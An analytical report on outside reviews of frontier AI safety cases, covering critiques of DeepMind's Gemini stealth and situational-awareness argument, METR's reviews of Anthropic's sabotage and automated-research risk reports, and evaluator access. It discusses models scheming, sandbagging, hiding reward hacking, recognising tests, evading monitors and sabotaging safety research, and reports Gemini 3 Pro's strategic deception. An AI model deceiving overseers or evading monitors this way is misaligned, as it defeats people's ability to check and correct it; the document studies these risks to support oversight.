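DeepMind did not tie the case's four-month limit to anything measurable. The company also has commercial reasons to give its models more situational awareness, because agents that understand their surroundings are more useful. It is therefore working to create one of the abilities that the case relies on the models lacking. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which observations would make the case invalid.

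The reviewers assumed that DeepMind had accepted its own objections as residual risks, though it had neither estimated those risks nor justified accepting them. Because so many defeaters were unresolved, the reviewers judged the case incomplete and did not try to assess overall confidence in it.

### How much the test results support

Two reviewers applied Assurance 2.0's comparison of likelihoods to each claim about the tests. They gave ratings in words because numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap.

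| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Gemini did badly on the tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
| Gemini lacks the ability | Weak support | Weak support |

The bottom row matters most because it covers what the safety case has to establish for real deployments. A weak rating still counts slightly in DeepMind's favour, but the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests, since nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks are versions of the configuration-file problem. A model could also fail these tasks because it gives up too soon or uses tools badly.

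The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tasks, covering tracks and evading the automated monitor, provided much evidence. Poor results on the others could reflect weak planning, for example. The two reviewers found that producing the ratings made them examine the evidence more carefully, but said the ratings themselves were "not directly useful".

### Whether supervised people can cause severe harm

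DeepMind's argument that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth depends on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling for this premise in the paper, only a short paragraph on oversight's past success in preventing sabotage.

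Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the Knight Capital losses of 2012 against this premise. In both, a faulty change passed through ordinary controls. At Knight Capital, the change sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes. Nobody needed to hide anything, and they argue that access to an important system and the failure of the usual checks were what mattered.

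Both events were accidents, so their relevance depends on what the premise means. Taken literally, the premise covers accidents, so the CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample if losses above $1 billion count as severe. DeepMind might not accept that threshold, since a day of crashed computers may not "significantly harm humanity". Knight Capital's losses were below even the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

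DeepMind's supporting paragraph suggests a narrower meaning, that supervised people cannot deliberately cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. The accidents weaken this claim but do not refute it, because nobody was trying to cause harm. Checks on a software update mostly examine the update, whatever its author's motives. If an honest mistake can get through and cost billions, a deliberate fault might too, and its author would only have to seem careless.

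The outage shows that a harmful change sometimes gets through, but not that a saboteur could rely on it, because companies release enormous numbers of updates and very few cause a disaster. The saboteur would also have to know which fault would do great damage. A single accident is also poor evidence about plans that need many hidden steps, since the first failure would probably prompt an investigation.

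The reviewers mention a better counterexample only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of about €4.9 billion after one of its traders had hidden unauthorised bets. The trader wanted to make money for the bank, not to damage it, but deliberately hid the bets, and the loss was well above $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that this trader was exceptionally stealthy. It would then need a measure of stealth that doesn't depend on whether the person got away with it. Otherwise, no example could count against the premise.

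DeepMind's paragraph has another weakness. Few employees want to sabotage their employer, so a history with little sabotage is only weak evidence that oversight would stop someone who wanted to, as a misaligned model might.

### The three countercases

In their first countercase, the reviewers challenge DeepMind's use of the tests. They give six arguments and hold that any one of them, if strong, would be enough. Besides raising sandbagging and the narrow range of tasks, they point out that the tests record only what a model does and cannot show what it knows, so a model that notices a restriction and leaves it alone gets the same score as one that never noticed it.

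They also argue that tests of a system's outward behaviour can never provide enough assurance where severe harm is possible, because safety engineers may need to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. To show that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about three billion independent trials without a failure:

(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 billion

This objection is less damaging to DeepMind than it looks, because the company was testing for an ability, not estimating how often a random fault occurs. Someone who cannot read Greek will fail a second Greek exam as surely as the first, so a few well-chosen tests can reveal a lot. The more serious doubt is whether DeepMind chose the right tests and whether Gemini performed as well as it could on them.

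The second countercase concerns oversight. DeepMind does not say who checks the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the system down. The reviewers add that people come to trust automated output and to ignore frequent alarms. Copies of one model also share flaws, so many could fail in the same way at once, which is less likely with a group of employees.

In the third countercase, the reviewers argue that even excellent tests of a model are insufficient without evidence about the company. They want to know how DeepMind controls changes after testing, how it protects the test software from errors and tampering, who has the authority to stop a release, and whether the safety staff have the right skills and working culture. The last point has the least support. The reviewers note that DeepMind's researchers called a threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and said that the human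 scores "should be taken with a pinch of salt". They suggest that a company with proper competency checks would have caught such weaknesses before relying on the results. But the researchers did catch these weaknesses and published them, and holding such admissions against a developer gives other developers a reason to leave them out.

The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the countercases and then omitted them to save space. Readers therefore cannot check each step of the countercases as they can check DeepMind's argument.

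### Whether the reviewers applied a fair standard

The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on a deployment, although they could not tell whether it had. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, a public summary of the model and its tests, cites the case, but DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. If the case was only a research exercise, faults such as the missing hazard log matter much less. The reviewers acknowledge that DeepMind may also have had a hazard log that it did not publish, so their findings apply to the public case and not necessarily to the company's internal work.

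Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which the reviewers do not cite, supports their choice of standard. It applies the same argument and tests to a newer model. Google says this approach is too new to have explicit criteria for accepting risk. But when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", Google replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Google was using the argument to answer an objection to a model it was releasing, so it is reasonable to judge the argument by the standard for a release.

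The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, following Leveson's advice on countering developers' confirmation bias. That approach can also bias reviewers, and nobody had a chance to test their objections as they had tested DeepMind's case. A conversation could have settled some of the objections, such as whether "internal deployment" meant all of Google. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

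Some of the reviewers' criticisms also concern form more than substance. For example, they fault DeepMind for an argument that needs only one of two claims to be true, because their guidance discourages such arguments. The conclusion still follows if the premises are true, so the objections that matter are those to the premises.

### DeepMind's later work

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review or a revised version of the case. Two Google documents published after the case but shortly before the review address some of the same problems.

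One problem is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Google ran automated checks for it on Gemini 3 Pro, and staff read some of the test transcripts. They found several examples of the model indicating that it knew it was in an artificial environment, but none of sandbagging. Google also rated the model's written reasoning as comprehensible in 99.98% of transcripts and informative about the model's output in 99.85%. This is more evidence than DeepMind offered for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, readable reasoning can still leave something out, and Google claims that the reasoning reflects the model's real thinking only on tasks where reasoning is necessary.

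The model's remarks about its environment also suggest it has some knowledge of its own situation. Gemini 3 Pro solved only three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges, but these mostly test whether a model acts on such knowledge.

The other document is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the company updated six days before the date on the earliest copy of the review. The framework introduces a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches this level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company. These assessments could provide the risk estimates that the reviewers found missing, but only for models that reach the level. Google treats the risk from a model below all its levels as acceptable because it expects such a model to lack the necessary abilities.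 The company's general policy therefore now relies on the same kind of inference from test results that the reviewers rated as weakly supported.

For a model at the new level, Google can accept the risk if the safeguards are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second option depends on what tendencies the model has, a question the reviewers raised in their first notes but never developed. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, and attributes the sabotage seen in its tests largely to role-playing and pursuing goals too single-mindedly. An inability argument is supposed to hold whatever a model's tendencies are, but the weaker the evidence of inability, the more those tendencies matter. Google requires a safety case only at its higher,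 "critical" levels, so a model could reach the new level for stealth and situational awareness without anyone having to write a successor to the case the reviewers examined.

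## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The reviewers of the DeepMind case worked mostly from public documents, but Anthropic has also given its drafts and some unpublished evidence to an outside reviewer, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments about risk. METR agreed every time that the risk was low, but in one review it concluded that Anthropic's argument had not shown this.

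### How METR rates a claim

METR picks out the claims that carry most of the argument and rates each one separately. The scheme appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025):

| Rating | What METR asks |
|---|---|
| Adequacy of information | Does Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or could it easily settle an ambiguity by sharing more? |
| Analytical rigour | Does the reasoning support the claim, and does Anthropic judge the strength of its evidence correctly? |
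| Agreement | Does strong evidence support the claim, whether it comes from Anthropic or from elsewhere? |

Because METR can draw on evidence from elsewhere, it can agree with a claim that Anthropic has argued for badly.

METR also grades each problem it finds. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the main conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the main conclusion.

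These grades measure how much an issue damages the conclusion, not how much it damages the argument. If METR already believes the conclusion for other reasons, it may grade even a fatal flaw in Anthropic's argument as only significant. The absence of critical issues therefore doesn't mean that the argument works.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 as practice for the fuller arguments that its own policy would require for more capable models. Besides examining nine pathways to catastrophe, it made three general claims:

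1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It also agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk and judged the evidence strong enough overall to support the conclusion.

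METR's main objection was about how the second and third claims fit together. Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals came largely from its behaviour in tests, and a model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic replied that Opus 4 could not keep up such a deception without revealing it in its written reasoning. That reply relied on the second claim, which covers only complex tasks, but METR thought that recognising a test might be simple enough to fall outside it. Training could also teach a model to act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing anything down. METR rated this gap in the argument a significant issue, though it still considered such hidden misalignment unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

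Another significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the pathways that involved sabotaging safety research or corrupting the training data of later models. METR pointed out that without precautions, current systems might already be able to do these things.

Some of the minor issues involve evidence that is accurate but proves little. Anthropic cited how easily people can trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that being easy to trick has little to do with ability. Anthropic also cited trials in which auditors had found faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. This is a form of error seeding, and METR raised the usual objection that the planted faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that the auditors would find a rare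 or subtle one.

A third example concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. Anthropic had penalised the hacks it caught, which could have taught the model to hide them. The company argued that this had not happened. Mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as hacks in its code, and Anthropic said the mentions should have fallen faster if the model were learning to hide. METR did not think this was obvious. The equal rates are evidence against hiding only if hiding would probably have produced a different pattern, and Anthropic had not shown that it would.

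#### An answer that changed under questioning

Early in the review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. Such penalties can teach a model to leave such reasoning out, which would make what it writes poor evidence of what it is doing.

Anthropic first indicated that the amount of this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but it would have gone uncorrected if METR had not asked for details. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers know about this correction only because METR chose to describe it.

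The published review lists nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 minor and six significant ones in an earlier version. Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier issues by revising its report, and METR had added some new ones. The earlier figures are therefore a better guide than the final count to how reliable Anthropic's first draft was.

#### The internal review and Anthropic's response

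Anthropic also asked its own Alignment Stress-Testing team to criticise the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the team's review, which Anthropic published alongside METR's. According to Bowman, the team had the same information as the report's writers, checked the facts, reanalysed many of the results, and disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. METR received a draft of this review soon after starting its own, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it might seem.

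Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, largely accepted both reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for a consensus. They also said the exercise had led Anthropic to change how it trains its models, with the aim of making their written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. These changes answer METR's main objection better than any rewording of the report could, but they help only with later models, because Opus 4 had already finished its training.

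### Claude Opus 4.6 and hidden goals

In March 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had sent one version on 11 February and the other on 3 March. The report covered eight pathways, since it no longer treated leaks that harm the developer as a separate one. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the later version, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It rated the four general claims as follows:

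| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| 2. Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
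| 4. The model's limits, together with Anthropic's security and monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The second claim reports a result. That result is evidence that the model has no dangerous goals only to the extent that the assessment would have revealed them, which the third claim is meant to establish. METR accepted the second claim, that Anthropic had looked and found nothing, but doubted the third, that the search could be relied on to find a model that was hiding something.

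METR had two main reasons for its doubt. First, tests by Anthropic and others had produced examples of clearly misaligned behaviour, such as cheating, and the alignment assessment had missed some of them. None was very serious, but an assessment that misses minor misbehaviour may also miss more serious misbehaviour. Second, models can often tell when they are being tested. Anthropic replied that it generated many test scenarios afresh for each run. That prevents a model from recognising a scenario it has seen before, but METR expected models to notice that even new scenarios were artificial.

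METR also found little evidence about the upper limit of Opus 4.6's capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a small staff survey, made few falsifiable predictions, and had not trained the model to hide its reasoning to measure how well it could learn to do so. Anthropic also had not said, even roughly, how often or in what ways a model would have to misbehave before the company concluded that the model's goals were dangerous. Without such a standard, Anthropic can explain away each new example of misbehaviour as too minor to matter.

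METR still agreed with the main conclusion, partly because people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. METR said it would have been less confident without this record. Like any record of good behaviour, it is better evidence about the model's abilities than about its goals.

Anthropic listed the conditions under which its conclusions would also apply to later models. One of METR's objections was that the list should have included the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. If one did, Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage research at other companies would be much weaker, even if nothing at Anthropic had changed.

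#### Answers that readers cannot check

METR dropped or downgraded some issues after Anthropic sent it information privately. One issue concerned Opus 4.6, which refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. METR initially objected that Anthropic needed to explain the cause before giving the decrease much weight as evidence. Anthropic gave METR an explanation that the public has not seen, and METR withdrew the objection, marking it "Issue resolved by private correspondence".

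Another issue concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks to see whether any of them rewarded seeking power. METR considered the information about this scan inadequate and rated the issue significant. Anthropic then shared more results. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had checked those tasks and found that they looked no more worrying than the rest. METR lowered its rating of the issue to minor.

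Private information could also raise doubts. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. The correction made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more likely to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

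METR's labels are much better than saying nothing, because they show that someone raised an objection and that METR was satisfied with the answer. But a reader has to trust METR's judgment of that answer, which is still missing from the risk report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included in the report the information it had shared privately. A later reviewer who sees only the report would have good reason to raise the same objections.

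### The survey of 16 staff

In May 2026, METR published a review of a different argument, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It concerned automated research. An AI system that could do scientific research by itself might speed up the development of weapons or of more powerful AI, leaving people too little time to respond. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 in this way was very low. Simplified, the argument was:

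```
Staff do not think Opus 4.6 can replace an entry-level researcher.
  -> Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research.
  -> It cannot fully automate research in other key fields.
  -> The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low.
```

Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of sixteen employees because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's tests of independent work that those tests could no longer show what the model couldn't do. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could directly replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

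The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who thought the chance was 1% and employees who thought it was 49% would have had to choose the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rates this a significant issue and recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

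Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. However, one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be a reason to discard the person's original answer, but not to count it as a no.

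| | Lowest answer | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial responses | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| As Anthropic reported them after the follow-up | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| As METR says it should have reported them | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Another weakness of the follow-up is that Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If the question was confusing, some of the other 11 may have misunderstood it too, and a conversation might have moved some of their answers toward more risk. Correcting only the answers that implied more risk makes the result look more reassuring, even when every correction is right. METR rated the possible pressure on employees a minor issue and had no reason to think it was strong in this case, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

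The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the company's main inputs in deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher tier in Anthropic's safety policy. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both the wording and the small number of participants minor issues. It was more sceptical about whether employees can judge such things at all, because its own trials with software developers had shown how poorly people estimate AI's effect on their work.

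The later steps of the argument had problems that no survey could fix. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, assuming that a model that could not automate AI research could not automate biology or cybersecurity research either. METR thought this was probably right, but Anthropic had given no argument for it. In the last step, Anthropic assumed that danger requires full automation. METR described a system that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses all the results while people only choose the direction of the research. Such a system would not count as full automation, but it could speed up AI development enormously.

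#### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It was uncertain whether the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to establish that the risk was low. It also found the report's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

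Evidence from outside the report persuaded METR. Its own tests had shown limits to what Opus 4.6 could do, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR graded none of the issues as critical, but without this evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some of them as critical.

Much of that evidence came from months of public experience that Anthropic did not yet have when it released the model in February, though the conclusion may well have been true then. If a company releases a model on a weak argument and nothing goes wrong, people have more reason to think the model was safe, but the argument is no better. The company could use the same argument for its next model, which might be more dangerous. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

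#### Issues dropped before the revision

METR wrote two versions of this review. The original assessed Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make and left out one significant and one minor issue.

The original review found a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, because of the missing survey answer. The updated review found no significant problem, but a footnote explains that this assumes Anthropic will correct the count. METR published both versions, explained the differences, recommended the original to readers, and promised another update if the actual revisions affected its views. The March reviews had worked in a similar way, as METR expected Anthropic to change the public report to match the version METR had received on 3 March.

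Even so, a promise to correct the report does not answer an objection, just as a promise to add a safeguard does not. Anyone who read only the updated review would see "Sufficient" beside a claim whose evidence was still misreported in the risk report. It would be safer to keep the original rating, note that a revision is expected, and change the rating once someone has checked the revised text.

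### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post also reports that Anthropic found a gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that nobody had noticed for eleven months. METR had suspected in March that Anthropic's experiments contained undetected mistakes. This mistake was in a safeguard rather than an experiment, but it shows how long a company can rely in good faith on something that isn't working.

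The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, one of which is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for this kind of separate completeness claim.

Another claim is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice. Four subclaims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. Each supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are largely independent. But if earlier models were also good at passing assessments, the experience with those models and the assessment of the current ones could mislead for the same reason. Anthropic can't rely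 heavily on its safeguards either, because it considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if this kind of misalignment exists.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument. Two of them, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that they may be better at acting covertly, are close to the objections METR raised in March. Listing them is an improvement but doesn't answer them, because the conclusion still depends partly on the alignment assessment. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. This review might catch errors, but it is poor evidence about hidden goals, since a model with hidden goals could write the same review as one without them.

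#### METR's October review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of that section. The reviewers called it relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the additional evidence METR had obtained for earlier reviews. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, and METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

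So METR had again accepted a conclusion while doubting how Anthropic reached it. Its agreement should count for somewhat less here than in the earlier reviews, because private questioning had uncovered the problem with training pressure in 2025 and the faulty experiment in 2026. A review based on one document is unlikely to find mistakes of that kind.

#### A threshold that models may have crossed

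In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR returned to automated research, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

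The threshold appears to be the one for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that AI capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and that it must be plausible that AI caused the increase. METR had found that the February argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, and a threshold of this kind covers that possibility.

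Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

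The public statement may have been literally correct, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. METR's own later measurements show the size of that uncertainty. It compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier trend, using a score that combines many tests:

| METR's analysis | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
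| Range from uncertainty in the models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of that speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, research as a whole may speed up by less, because a researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

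The uncertainty is too large for a difference between 1.97 and 2 to show that a model is below the threshold. An early warning is meant to come before the danger is certain, and the developer has the burden of proof, so Anthropic should treat a plausible crossing as a reason to act. A plausible crossing does not mean that catastrophe was likely. METR's two conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it while the risk is still low.

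Others went further than METR's review. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gave the personal opinion that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

#### Conclusions without the evidence

Readers could check much less of the November findings than of the earlier ones. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic redacted relatively small amounts of technical detail, and METR thought this struck a reasonable balance. In March 2026 there were five redactions, and METR said the hidden information had little influence on its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the kinds of evidence it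 could and could not discuss, and said much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their research. This is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions still prevent outsiders from judging whether METR interpreted ambiguous evidence correctly. Agreement between METR and Anthropic cannot replace an independent check, because both were looking at the same hidden data.

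## Who should review, and with what access

METR could not have challenged Anthropic's public estimate without seeing the private one. But a reviewer who sees the evidence for an objection must also recognise the problem, be free to report it and get someone to act. The chance that an objection changes a decision is the product of these four chances, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps went well:

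P(objection has an effect) = P(sees) × P(recognises) × P(reports) × P(company acts)

If each step had an 80% chance of success (an invented figure), the objection would have an effect only 41% of the time, and complete access would raise that only to 51%. QinetiQ had a formal role in the Nimrod safety case but never read the reports.

Recognising a problem often takes experience that the writers lack. METR, for example, had run trials with software developers that gave it a reason to distrust Anthropic's staff survey. Another expert in language models might have missed that reason. A company could therefore start from the premises that would do the most damage if false, and look for reviewers who have seen similar premises fail. For DeepMind's premise about supervised employees, a fraud investigator might be more useful than another machine learning researcher.

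### Assigned and sincere critics

A company can appoint someone to argue against its safety case, or it can look for someone who really doubts it. Researchers have studied both kinds of critic in the laboratory.

*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Charles Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of experiments in which people typically worked on a business problem. Some received only an expert's recommended plan. Others also received either a devil's advocate's critique of the plan's assumptions or a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, which is called dialectical inquiry. Overall, devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert's plan alone, but dialectical inquiry had no consistent advantage over the plan alone.

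This is a reason to attack a safety case's assumptions directly rather than invent a complete alternative. The countercases to DeepMind's argument were closer to critiques than to rival plans, so it doesn't count against them.

Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, compared sincere dissenters with people assigned to play devil's advocate. The rest of the group either knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that they disagreed with it, or did not know their real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. This was true even when the devil's advocate was known to agree with the assigned position, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the criticism, perhaps because people find it easier to dismiss an argument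 that someone was told to make.

Neither result transfers directly to a safety review. The laboratory groups worked briefly on problems they had just met, and nobody's job depended on the answer. A safety reviewer may spend months with the evidence and can ask for more. Nemeth and colleagues also measured the solutions a group produced, not whether the dissenter found a fatal flaw the authors had missed. Role-playing may also weaken a written review less than it weakens a conversation, since readers can check a specific objection whether or not its author believes it.

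The experiments still support having a critic, but they give weaker support for preferring one who actually disagrees. Before assigning someone to argue against the conclusion, a company could ask its staff and outside experts whether any of them disagree with it. It may need both kinds of critic, because an assigned critic has permission to say things that a doubtful employee might keep quiet about.

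### METR's access at Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic has grown in stages. For the 2025 pilot, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For its review of the February 2026 argument about automated research, METR had five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In both cases METR depended on Anthropic to choose the documents and answer accurately.

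Anthropic also had the right to veto the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, or to redact any part of it, but did neither. An unused veto can still matter, because reviewers who know about it may soften a finding before the company objects, and readers have no way to see that change.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, to narrow and eventually close the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff now have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

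Removing the veto did not give METR full control over what it publishes. Its November assessment was heavily redacted, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it, so readers could at least tell how much they were taking on trust.

Such notices can be incomplete. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved several companies, METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It removed some details that supported its main claims and did not mention the removals in the text. A company could also withdraw at any point, for any reason. However, METR sent participants the draft a week before publication to notify them, and did not ask for their approval.

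### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than the promise implied. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

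Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

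The table sets the terms for Apollo and Transluce beside METR's old and new terms at Anthropic.

| Reviewer | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 review | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR at Anthropic, new terms | Employee-like access for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
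| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records in the first stage | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
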